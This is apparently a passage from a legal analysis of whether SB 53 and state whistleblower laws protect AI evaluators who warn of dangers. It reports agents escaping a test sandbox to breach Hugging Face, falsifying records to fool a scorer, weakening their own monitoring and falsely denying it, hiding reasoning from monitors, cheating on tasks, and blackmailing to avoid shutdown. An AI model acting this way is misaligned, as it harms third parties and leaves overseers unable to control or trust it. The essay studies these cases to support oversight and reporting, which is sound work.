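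As Ganz and Koch point out, states do not consistently protect "duty speech", so an employer may be able to argue that a red-teamer's report is unprotected because making it was part of her job. New York's section 740 avoids this problem by protecting employees "whether or not within the scope of the employee's job duties".

New Jersey's courts reached a similar result without such wording. In *Lippman v. Ethicon* (2015), a doctor who assessed the safety of a company's medical products had pushed for recalls and lost his job. The state's supreme court held that the whistleblower law protects such "watchdog" employees on the same terms as other employees. By contrast, Minnesota's supreme court had ruled in *Kidwell v. Sybaritic* (2010) against a company lawyer who warned managers about misconduct as part of his job. Minnesota's legislature later amended the state's whistleblower law.

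California law is less certain. Section 1102.5 expressly covers reports that are part of an employee's job, but it requires a suspected violation of law. SB 53's danger clause does not mention job duties. An employer could argue that legislators knew how to protect such reports and chose not to. The better argument is that they did not need to mention job duties, because the clause covers only employees whose work involves these risks and lets them report to their managers. If reports made as part of the job did not count, the clause would exclude most of the warnings those employees are likely to give.

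## Signs of deceptive behaviour

An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, can do damage even when its user has harmless aims. It may break a rule to finish a task and then report that it did the work properly. An evaluator who sees this does not have to show that an attacker exists. That was a difficulty with jailbreaks, which do harm only when someone wants forbidden help.

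The strength of her evidence depends largely on where the behaviour occurred.

| Where the model misbehaved | Likelihood | Timing | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a test built to provoke deception | Weak, because testers created the temptation | Weak, unless customers will soon create the same conditions | Clear about the conduct, but the victims are usually fictional |
| In a test where nobody prompted it | Better, because the model misbehaved during ordinary tasks | Good if the model is on sale or about to be | Clear about the conduct, but often not about any injury |
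| In real use | Strong, because it has already happened | Strong, unless the company has fixed the cause | Strong, if the evaluator can say who could get hurt |

The evaluator does not have to prove that the model meant to deceive. The Chambers factors concern harm, and a false report that a safety check took place is equally dangerous whether the model produced it deliberately or by mistake.

### Deception that testers provoke

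*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes frontier models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled material and coached whistleblowers while working as agents in high-stakes scenarios. The case studies follow experiments from 2025 in which models did things like blackmail a user to avoid being shut down.

An employer would object that the testers designed the scenario. They chose the model's goal, added an obstacle and made misconduct an easy way around it. The result shows that the model can behave this way, but not how often it will face such a situation.

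Suppose an evaluator tells an agent to shorten waiting times at an imaginary hospital and warns that it will be replaced if it misses the target. In 30 of 100 runs, the agent changes patients' records to make the patients look ready to go home. If no customer will let the agent edit records, the evaluator is in the same position as Braga, who feared a use of his armour that officials had ruled out. If the company is about to sell the agent to hospitals to do this job, with waiting-time targets and access to records, the test closely resembles the planned use. The 30% rate may still overstate how often the agent would do this in real hospitals, but the evaluator can say who could get hurt and when.

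### What a cheating rate says about injury

Models also misbehave when nobody tries to make them. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, averaged over 25 scenarios. At the other extreme, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

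UK AISI found cheating in its cyber tests too, although it had not prompted any model to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives a rate of 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol (about 60 of 475 runs) and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7. The true rates could be higher because UK AISI used an automated monitor that may miss some cases. When the testers asked about the cheating afterwards, most models would not admit wrongdoing.

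A cheating rate does not identify any particular injury. Another team lost some work when the file was deleted. To infer a danger from the rate, an evaluator needs to know what job the agent will do and what happens when it does that job dishonestly.

A hospital might use an agent to check 10,000 prescriptions a month for dangerous drug combinations. Suppose one prescription in 200 contains such a combination. If the agent skipped 0.8% of the checks and recorded them as done, it would miss about five dangerous prescriptions a year. If it skipped 62.8%, it would miss about 377. If the agent formatted spreadsheets instead, neither rate would threaten anyone's health.

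This calculation is valid only if the agent would cheat as often in the hospital as it did in the test. It might not, because Gray Swan's scenarios involve different work. The evaluator would get a better estimate by running the agent on old prescriptions and counting the checks it skips.

A whistleblower might also argue that cheating is a warning sign of worse behaviour, a view reported by Cawley (2026) in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face breach offers some support, as it says that cheating became more common during the training that led to the breach. But most of that cheating involved finding answers on public websites or in earlier versions of files. Many models cheat in this way without attacking a company, so a tribunal would need a closer link between the cheating and the serious harm.

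### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness makes results harder to interpret. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will look safer than it is. But a model may also treat an obviously invented scenario as a game and do things it would not do in real work, so an alarming result can be misleading.

Testers can look for this by comparing how often a model cheats when its written reasoning describes a test and when it describes real work. *When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure*, a study of four models on a simple coding task, made this comparison for the older Claude Opus 4. The table applies the same method to two imaginary models, each with 1,000 runs.

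| | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct in the 800 runs that mention a test | 0 | 80 |
| Misconduct in the 200 runs that do not | 10 | 0 |
| Overall rate | 1% | 8% |
| Rate in runs that do not mention a test | 5% | 0% |

Model C has the worse overall rate, but Model B is probably more dangerous in real use. If Model B's developer cited the 1% figure against an employee, she could reply that the rate was five times as high when the model showed no sign of noticing the test. Model C's developer could use the same method to defend its model against the 8% figure.

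Neither argument would be conclusive. A model may detect a test without mentioning it, and 200 runs without misconduct are consistent with a true misconduct rate of up to about 1.5%. An employee also cannot win just by arguing that evaluation awareness makes all the company's reassuring results unreliable. That argument removes a reason to think the model is safe, but she still needs evidence that it is dangerous.

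An employer also can't dismiss misconduct just because the model knew it was being tested. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were taking a scored test, but they broke into a real company.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. The test, ExploitGym, ran with some safeguards off and was supposed to be isolated from the internet. The agents got onto the internet anyway and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation.

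OpenAI's report shows that the trouble had begun two months earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 8 | During training, an agent tried to get internet access it was not supposed to have, and failed |
| May 26 | Other agents succeeded. Around this time an internal team noticed forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Agents took control of an internal software service. A security alert led staff to the test, but they let it continue |
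| July 5–7 | After the service failed, OpenAI found the intrusion, made repairs and resumed its cyber tests |
| July 8–13 | Agents reached the internet again and, from July 11, broke into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a breach |
| July 19–21 | A new alert led OpenAI to discover its agents' role. It told Hugging Face and then the public |

The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials for its live systems, and copied four private code repositories and some private data. They also got into the workspace of a customer of Modal, a cloud-computing company, and used someone's account on another service. OpenAI says its own customers' data was not affected. KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that the campaign involved more than 17,000 automated actions within hours.

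Two researchers from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the records at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unapproved channel and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some falsified parts of their own records to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI says that these attempts did not affect the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see, and that it found little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers.

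OpenAI says the agents were trying to pass the test. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Wijk and colleagues think the main aim was to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. They also found that agents joined the attack despite recognising it was outside their task.

OpenAI blames a combination of impossible tasks, very long working times, and messages from other agents that drew the agents away from their goal. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their channel. By that measure, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other.

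That figure would be useful to a whistleblower, because a claim that agents sometimes misbehave is vague. The whistleblower could instead report that a particular agent tends to leave its test environment when its task is impossible, and that next week's test contains such tasks. That report would identify a cause and give a reason to expect the harm soon.

### The Medicare portal and the weakened monitors

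In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

Suppose an OpenAI employee had discovered the breach in July. She could name the agent, the system and the date, so her report would be specific and the likelihood of the breach would be beyond dispute. But a breach of health data does not necessarily endanger anyone's health. Her claim would be much stronger if the agent could have changed information that doctors rely on, such as a patient's allergies.

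If she told only the Australian government, which had the most use for the information, SB 53's danger clause would probably not protect her, because it does not list foreign governments as recipients.

On October 20, OpenAI disclosed two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), reports that OpenAI thought the cause could be "benign" over-persistence, in which the agents tried too hard to finish their work, but said it had no satisfying explanation.

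These cases resemble *Aquino* because somebody or something had weakened a protection already in use. The false denial makes the danger worse, since people who believe it will not repair the monitor. But an employee who reported only that an agent had weakened a monitor would make the same mistake as the man who reported an alarm that reset itself. She would also have to say what the monitor was meant to catch and who might get hurt if it missed it.

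OpenAI's uncertainty about the cause could help either side. The company could say that nobody knows whether the failure will happen again. The employee could answer that a company that cannot explain a failure has no good reason to believe the problem is fixed. Her argument seems better, particularly if the same agents are still in use.

Other incidents could help her show that such behaviour recurs. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to hide something. The list does not include the number of tasks agents completed honestly, so it cannot be used to calculate how often such behaviour occurs. She should pick out the cases that most resemble hers.

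### SB 53's exception for tests of deception

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. Three of the four kinds of incident involve actual harm, such as an injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth requires no actual harm and, as Public.Law reproduces the definition, covers a model that deceives its developer to "subvert the controls or monitoring" the developer has in place. The deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" and happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

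The exception is meant to avoid discouraging testing. Developers test for deception by trying to cause it, and they might test less if they had to report every success.

It is less clear whether the exception covers a breakout during a hacking test such as ExploitGym. A company could argue that the test is designed to make models defeat security controls, with safeguards off, and that defeating the test's own controls is the same kind of behaviour. The word "context" also suggests that the exception covers more than the exact task testers set.

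The better reading is that it does not cover the Hugging Face breach. "This behavior" refers to deceiving the developer to get around the developer's controls. ExploitGym was designed to measure whether a model could exploit a particular piece of software, not to elicit that kind of deception. OpenAI has also said publicly that its models' actions were unintended, so it would be awkward for the company to argue that it had designed the test to produce them.

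Whether the exception applies could depend on the design of the test. If testers put an agent in a mock security system and tell it to get out without alerting the monitor, any deception inside the mock system falls within the exception. If the agent then deceives the company's real monitors to reach the internet, it has gone beyond what the testers set out to elicit, and the exception should no longer apply.

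Even without the exception, the breach may not have been a critical safety incident, because breaking through a barrier is not deception in the ordinary sense. Falsifying records to fool a scorer is deception, but a judge would have to decide whether an automated scorer is part of the developer's "controls or monitoring". The deception would also have to demonstrate a greater risk of catastrophe. The agent that falsely denied weakening a monitor comes closer to the definition, but the denial came afterwards, so a company could argue that the agent did not use deception to get past the monitoring.

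Jonathan Snow, an official from the Office of Emergency Services, said at a hearing on August 10 that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. LawAI thinks it is "far from clear" whether the breach triggered the reporting laws of California, New York or Illinois. Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI published its technical report, which described agents trying to fool the graders. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* says that OpenAI has since asked for a stricter law.

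The exception's position matters more to a whistleblower than its scope, because it appears in the definition of a critical safety incident, while the danger clause depends on the definition of a catastrophic risk, which has no such exception. One of the ways a catastrophic risk can arise under that definition is through a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", and the definition does not require evidence of this to come from outside a test. When legislators put an exception in one definition and leave it out of the next, judges usually assume they did so on purpose.

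An employee may cite deception that her own test provoked as evidence of danger. The company need not report the test result to the state as an incident, but she may still be able to report the danger it reveals. The employer can argue, often correctly, that a provoked result is weak evidence, but that does not exclude the result altogether.

The exception could still affect her indirectly. SB 53 protects only covered employees, whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents. If she only runs tests that provoke deception, her employer might argue that nothing she studies can be a critical safety incident, so she is not covered. This argument should fail because the tests are meant to find out whether the model might also deceive outside a test, and that is assessing the risk of an incident.

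### A warning before the breach

Suppose that on July 6, 2026, an OpenAI evaluator in San Francisco had written to California's Attorney General. She knew that agents had reached the internet without permission in May, that others had taken control of an internal service in June, and that cyber tests would resume the next day with safeguards off. She warned that agents would get out again and attack another organisation's computers.

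Her warning would have proved correct within a week, but all that counts is what she knew or could readily have found out on July 6.

She had a strong case on likelihood and timing. Agents had got past OpenAI's controls more than once in six weeks, and the next test was a day away. She could not say which weakness the agents would use, but Johnston did not have to say which training exercise would injure someone. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the decision on June 27 not to stop the test. OpenAI could cite that decision to show that its staff saw no emergency, but Aquino's superiors also disagreed with him, and that did not make his belief unreasonable.

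The company's better argument would be that it had just removed the access that agents had misused and blocked the weaknesses it had found. The evaluator could reply that these repairs fixed particular weaknesses but not the agents' tendency to look for new ones. Whether that reply was reasonable would depend on how much she had seen. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not yet understand the significance of the agents' communications. If she had connected the May and June events, she might have understood the danger better than they did.

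She would probably have lost anyway, because she could not connect a breakout to an injury. Even if she had predicted exactly that agents would break into Hugging Face and copy its code and data, she would have been describing harm to a company's property and secrets, not to anyone's health or safety. The agents were looking for ways to pass a test, so she had no particular reason to expect them to break into the network of a hospital or power station.

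If she had known about the Medicare breach the month before, she could have shown that an OpenAI agent had already got into a health system. That would have made her fear for patients less speculative, although the breach's minor effects would have counted against her. SB 53 would also have required a catastrophic risk, and nothing in May or June came close to the harm that term requires. New York would not have required one, but she would still have needed a danger to somebody's health or safety.

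Reporting a violation might have served her better. According to FindLaw, section 1107.1 separately protects a covered employee who reasonably believes that the developer has broken SB 53's own rules. If OpenAI's published safety framework had promised a form of containment that the company was not providing, she could have reported that without predicting an injury. After the breach, an employee who reasonably believed that OpenAI had to report it as a critical safety incident could have used the same route if the company had not done so. Snow's later view that no report was due would not necessarily have made that belief unreasonable.

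### What the breach changes for later warnings

Since July 2026, employers have had a much weaker argument that it is speculative to fear AI agents will escape from a test and attack a third party's computers. The Board protected Aquino partly because attacks on aircraft had happened before, and an evaluator can now likewise point to an attack by AI agents. The Next Web reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, so an evaluator need not work at OpenAI to rely on this history.

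The breach also helps to show that harm could occur soon. OpenAI warns organisations to treat deliberate attacks by groups of agents as "a credible near-term threat". This warning is about criminals who copy the method, so it supports a report about a model that criminals could obtain more than a report about an accident in a test.

However, OpenAI's reforms give employers new arguments. The company stopped using the research model behind most of the attack and now monitors its agents' reasoning, tools and actions more closely (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). It also found that agents can be over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems in the test when they use the instructions and software that its customers get. An evaluator who ignored these changes would struggle to show that her belief was reasonable.

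A hundredfold reduction may still leave some danger. It would have cut the 700 agents that joined the attack to seven. The real number might have been zero, because the agents depended on one another's help, or more than seven, because OpenAI measured the reduction in preliminary experiments. The evaluator should find out whether the protections apply to the test that worries her, because OpenAI ran ExploitGym without them.

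A later warning still has to identify an injury, usually one that could come through the systems the agents could reach, because the breach itself does not show one. Suppose an evaluator in California learns that her company will run a hacking test next Monday on a copy of a water company's control system. The safeguards will be off, and some of the tasks have no solution. She discovers that the copy is still connected to the real system, which controls the chlorine in a city's drinking water. Her manager tells her that the agents will have no reason to use the connection.

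She can cite the Hugging Face breach to show that agents may well use such a connection, and OpenAI's figures on unsolved tasks to explain why. The test is scheduled for a specific date, and too much chlorine could poison thousands of people. An agent that changed the dose without human oversight could also create a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because a single incident might seriously injure more than 50 people. She would have a strong claim even though no agent has ever poisoned a water supply.

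## What evidence the standard shuts out

The evaluator who worries about the chlorine has a strong claim partly because the test could poison thousands of people. If she only suspected that the copy was still connected to the real system, her evidence would be weak, but she could strengthen it by checking. But if the system supplied only a village of 40 people, California's danger clause would not protect her even with proof that all 40 would die, because SB 53 requires a risk to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage.

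The Chambers factors exclude some evidence, and SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes other evidence. The remaining exclusions depend on who makes the report and who receives it.

### Forecasts, trends and tests nobody ran

Suppose a company's last three models scored 10%, 20% and 40% on a test of planning a biological attack, and an evaluator predicts that the next one will score about 80%. If the company has not started building that model, she cannot say who will have access to it, what safeguards it will have or when anyone could misuse it, even if her forecast is excellent. Illinois protects reports of an activity that "poses" a danger, and SB 53 uses the same verb, so her employer could also argue that an unbuilt model does not yet pose one.

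The evaluator has a much better claim once the company commits to a plan. Johnston got a hearing over a change her managers had only proposed. If training has begun, and a launch plan gives the release date and the safeguards, the evaluator can report the plan and use the trend as evidence of what the model will be able to do.

A trend across the whole industry is harder to report as a danger. Suppose ten companies sell models that give equally good help with building a weapon. If one company withdrew its model, attackers would use the other nine, so each company can truthfully say that its model adds almost no danger. A report about the Fable 5 jailbreak would probably have failed for the same reason. The ten models together may add a great deal of danger, but New York and California protect reports about the employer's own activities, and no employer controls all ten. An evaluator at the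 first company to release such a model would therefore have a better claim than one at the tenth, even if the models were identical.

Harm spread thinly over many people may count if it kills some of them, but probably won't if the harm to each person is minor. If a chatbot's health advice leads one user in a million to skip treatment and die each year, and 200 million people use it, about 200 people a year will die. A judge who followed *Abrahamsen* might look at the tiny risk to each user, while one who followed *Aquino* would look at all of them together. An employee with good evidence could win that argument. If the chatbot instead made each of those 200 million people lose ten minutes of sleep a night, the total loss would be large, but a judge is unlikely to call any one person's injury substantial, and better data on sleep would not change that.

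Employees also struggle to report a danger when the evidence for it is missing. Months before the Hugging Face breach, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter that 20 House Democrats sent to OpenAI in October 2026, which cited *The New York Times*.

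The two employees had identified a specific gap in monitoring. But that gap does not by itself show what the models would do or whom they would hurt, so their warning resembles the report of an alarm that reset itself. OpenAI later replayed the breach with its new monitors, which flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. The replay is good evidence that better monitoring would have helped, but it had not happened when the employees spoke.

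This gives companies an incentive to avoid testing, because thorough tests produce findings that staff can report, and without them staff may have only a suspicion. Companies can also restrict what outsiders see. In a letter to OpenAI, Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited reporting that the company had given the independent investigators of the breach data on only one week of the agents' operation.

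An evaluator can still base a claim on a missing test if other facts show that the activity is dangerous. Suppose the company's previous model could plan an attack, the new one is more capable, and the company has cancelled the test of the new model's safeguards. The evaluator would then be in much the same position as Johnston, who objected to unqualified safety reviewers for exercises that had already injured people.

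### The warnings in the Axios report

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, November 2026) reported that many employees no longer believed the two companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Mills about models that were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely, and several employees thought executives no longer grasped how severe the risks were.

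If one of these people had sent the same account to a regulator, it would probably have failed as a danger report because it does not identify a particular model, test or date, or anyone who might get hurt. The number of people who agree adds little, because *Lachance* requires a tribunal to examine the evidence for itself.

The sources may have known all of these details. But specific details can also reveal a company's secrets and help the company work out who spoke, so a careful source has good reasons to leave them out. A general warning in a newspaper is therefore poor evidence that its source had nothing more specific.

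An unreleased model was behind most of the attack on Hugging Face, so an employer would have a weak case if it argued that a model cannot endanger the public while it stays inside the company. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back even if that hurt the company, and OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

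To make the warning specific, an employee could report that Model D had escaped from its test environment in 3 of its last 20 runs, and that each time its written reasoning described a permitted task. She could add that on Monday the company would start using the model, with the same containment, to maintain software for a chain of dialysis clinics, and that a wrong setting on a dialysis machine can kill a patient. That report includes a hazard, a date and a group of people at risk. But it leaves out the larger worry that nobody knows how to control models of this kind, which seems to have troubled many of the sources most.

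### What SB 53's definition leaves out

The next table compares California's clause with the unmodified phrase "substantial and specific danger", which New York uses. It assumes that a covered employee has excellent evidence.

| Outside SB 53's definition | Example | Would the unmodified phrase cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm below the threshold | A model gives expert help with a chemical weapon that could kill or injure at most 40 people | Yes |
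| Harm from several incidents | An agent attacks hospitals by itself, and two patients die in each of 60 separate attacks | Yes |
| Attacks directed by a human | A criminal guides a model step by step as it shuts down a state's ambulance dispatch | Yes, with evidence that someone is likely to try |
| Information publicly available elsewhere | A model repeats a recipe for a poison from a published textbook | Probably not, because the model adds little danger |

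The hospital example involves 120 deaths, but no single incident kills more than 50 people. LawAI warns that a model could threaten hundreds of lives through separate channels and at different times without meeting the definition of a catastrophic risk. An employee could argue that 60 attacks by the same agent form one campaign and so count as one incident. That argument would be quite strong if the attacks happened over a weekend and shared a plan, as the hundreds of agents in the Hugging Face breach did, but weak if they happened over a year.

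The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers cyberattacks and crimes only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The Institute for Law & AI reads this as leaving out any cyberattack, murder or theft that a human directs, no matter how large. The definition also covers a model's help with making weapons, but only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. The institute gives the example of a model that offers extremely effective guidance on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. Such an attack could kill hundreds of people, but an employee who reported the model's advice would probably have no protection under the clause.

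It is unclear how much direction counts as supervision. A criminal who approves every step is supervising the model, but one who gives a single instruction and leaves it to run arguably is not. GPT-6.2 Astra typically worked for about 15 hours without human help to break into the UK's hardest simulated network, so this exclusion may cover fewer attacks as agents need less guidance. The San Francisco evaluator who reports that Model A can take over a hospital network by itself should argue that such an attack is unsupervised even if a person starts it.

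The exclusion for public information applies only if people can find the information "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model of the kind built by companies such as OpenAI). A company therefore cannot rely on the exclusion by showing that a rival's model gives the same answer, though it could still deny that its own model materially contributes to the risk. If a model combines facts from 50 scientific papers into a workable plan, the exclusion probably does not cover the plan, because nobody could find it in that form.

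The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government. If an employee thinks a federal agency's lawful use of her company's model could kill thousands of people, that risk would fall outside the definition.

Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has joined the critics of its narrow scope. He says it was a mistake that the law did not cover the Hugging Face breach (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

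### Contractors, outside evaluators and the press

A company might hire two people to attack the same model, one as an employee and one as a contractor. If both find the same jailbreak, SB 53's danger clause can protect only the employee. LawAI thinks contractors who work full-time for one company on long contracts might persuade a court to treat them as employees, but a red-teamer hired for two weeks could hardly make that argument.

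Outside evaluators are in a worse position. LawAI points out that SB 53 does not protect evaluation providers from retaliation, whether they report a danger or help a government investigation. A developer can punish an outside evaluator by cancelling the contract or refusing to share its next model. The evaluator's staff could not sue the developer for this under SB 53, because the developer does not employ them.

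Covered employees are also protected only if they report the danger to certain recipients. These include the state Attorney General and a manager, but not a newspaper or an outside evaluator, even one their company has hired. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure even when the danger is imminent. The danger clause would therefore not protect an employee for giving Axios every detail about Model D. Federal employees have more freedom, and Chambers won protection for several remarks she made to a *Washington Post* reporter.

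### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the research group that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager.

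Korbak, Wang and Balesni have each given a different account of why OpenAI fired them, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

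In a joint letter published on October 8, they urged OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and to keep its commitments to outside auditors. They also wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak up.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specific reasons. The company says in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

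Later that month, House Democrats sent a letter asking OpenAI to explain what the three dismissed researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside researchers who investigated the breach. The dismissed researchers deny giving outsiders any of OpenAI's confidential information.

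These accounts don't show that any of the three had reported a substantial and specific danger. Their letter concerns OpenAI's general approach to monitoring and outside audits, and they wrote it after losing their jobs. If OpenAI's account is correct, this was a dispute about confidential information.

Korbak might have no claim under the danger clause even if his account is correct. If he had told METR about a danger that met every part of the test, METR would still not be a permitted recipient, because it is a private non-profit and neither a government authority nor one of his managers. Talking to it as part of his job would not change that. He would have a better case if he had also reported the danger to a manager and could show that this report contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have fired him anyway.

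### Reporting a violation instead

An employee can avoid arguing about likelihood, timing and consequences by reporting that the company has broken a law. SB 53 makes this easier because it imposes new duties on AI developers, and a safety team may be the first to notice when a company fails to meet them.

A frontier developer must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Suppose a company announces that nobody has found a way past its biology filter, but an evaluator knows a contractor did last month. She can report the false statement without estimating the chance that anyone will build a weapon. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so it would help her to find out whether the people behind the announcement knew about the contractor's result.

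Large frontier developers must also follow the safety frameworks they publish, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including on loss of control. That allegation does not establish a violation. But an employee who knew that her company had skipped an assessment promised in its framework could report the omission as a violation in itself, even though it is poor evidence of danger and the assessment might have shown that the model was safe.

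Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. An employee can report a missed deadline. But most of the incidents the law lists involve harm that has already happened, so this duty does little to help her warn of a danger early.

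Reporting a violation has other advantages. LawAI explains that section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports one, including those outside SB 53's covered group, and lets them report to any government agency. An employee who reports a violation in confidence would also qualify for federal trade-secret immunity, which doesn't cover reports of lawful dangers. The state can probably do more about a violation, too. According to LawAI, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene where nobody has broken a law, whereas a violation of SB 53 can cost a company up to $1 million.

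The table shows which of the exclusions an employee could avoid in this way.

| What the danger test shuts out | Would reporting a violation help? |
|---|---|
| Forecasts about models not yet built | Rarely, because the company has usually not broken any law yet |
| Trends across the industry | Only if a particular company's conduct breaks a law |
| Small harms to a great many people | Only if another law covers them, such as a consumer-protection law |
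| Tests never run | Yes, if the company's framework promised them |
| Harm outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk | Only if the company has broken another law |
| Employees outside SB 53's covered group | Yes |
| Contractors and outside evaluators | Usually not in California |
| Reports to evaluators or the press | No |

SB 53's duties rarely help an employee report harm outside its definition, because they also mostly concern catastrophic risk. In the explosives example, the Institute for Law & AI also imagines that the company lies to the public about its test results. SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk would probably not apply, because conventional explosives are not among the weapons SB 53 lists. The employee would need to rely on another law, such as one against deceiving customers or investors.

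The framework duty is weak in a different way, because it depends on what the company promised. Staff at a company with a vague framework have very little to report. A company can also weaken a promise before breaking it, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. As Bullock and Arnold feared, some companies may promise less.

### Whether the exclusions are justified

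Suppose 1,000 people could report serious AI risks, a figure within the AI Whistleblower Initiative's estimate. If one in ten files a report each year and an expert needs five days to assess each one, the work would take 500 working days a year, or two to three full-time experts. Even if protecting contractors and outside evaluators doubled the number of experts needed, the state could afford to hire them.

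False alarms could cost employers more. Almost anyone who works on AI could write a plausible warning that models in general will become dangerous within a few years, and an employer would find it hard to prove the belief unreasonable. If the law protected such warnings, a company that fired a careless engineer who had once written one would have to defend the decision. This is a good reason to exclude unsupported forecasts and general alarm, but it does not justify the 50-person threshold, because a detailed report of a danger to 40 people is no more likely to be false than one of a danger to 60.

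Ganz and Koch cite a finding that whistleblowers uncover 40% of fraud in other industries, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. This supports protecting insiders who have specific evidence. It gives less support for protecting insiders who raise only general warnings, because someone who reports fraud can usually point to particular payments or records.

Excluding forecasts and trends can make it harder for policymakers to decide when to act. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) explains that they risk entrenching ineffective rules if they act too early and leaving society exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce more evidence about AI risks, and a reliable forecast might be more informative than a single jailbreak. But the state can demand forecasts from companies. It already requires large developers to send regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal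 use of models. Legislators could require those summaries to include the expected abilities of planned models, and an employee who knew that a summary was misleading could then report a violation.

Ganz and Koch recommend changing SB 53's definition to protect reports of danger regardless of how the harm would come about, ideally by using New York's wording. Their less ambitious option would keep the 50-person threshold but drop the list of ways a model can cause the harm. This would cover the bomb-maker and the attack on ambulance dispatch, but not the village of 40 people. New York's wording would cover all three but still exclude vague concerns, because it requires a specific danger.

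Trade secrets and security are better reasons for limiting who can receive a report than for limiting who can make one. A contractor who writes to the Attorney General reveals no more than an employee who sends the same letter, and SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public-records law. The Institute for Law & AI wants the law to let outside testers report risks to the government securely and confidentially. Ganz and Koch would also protect these testers and override any nondisclosure agreement that prevents a protected report. Both proposals would close a serious gap in the law without making secrets public.

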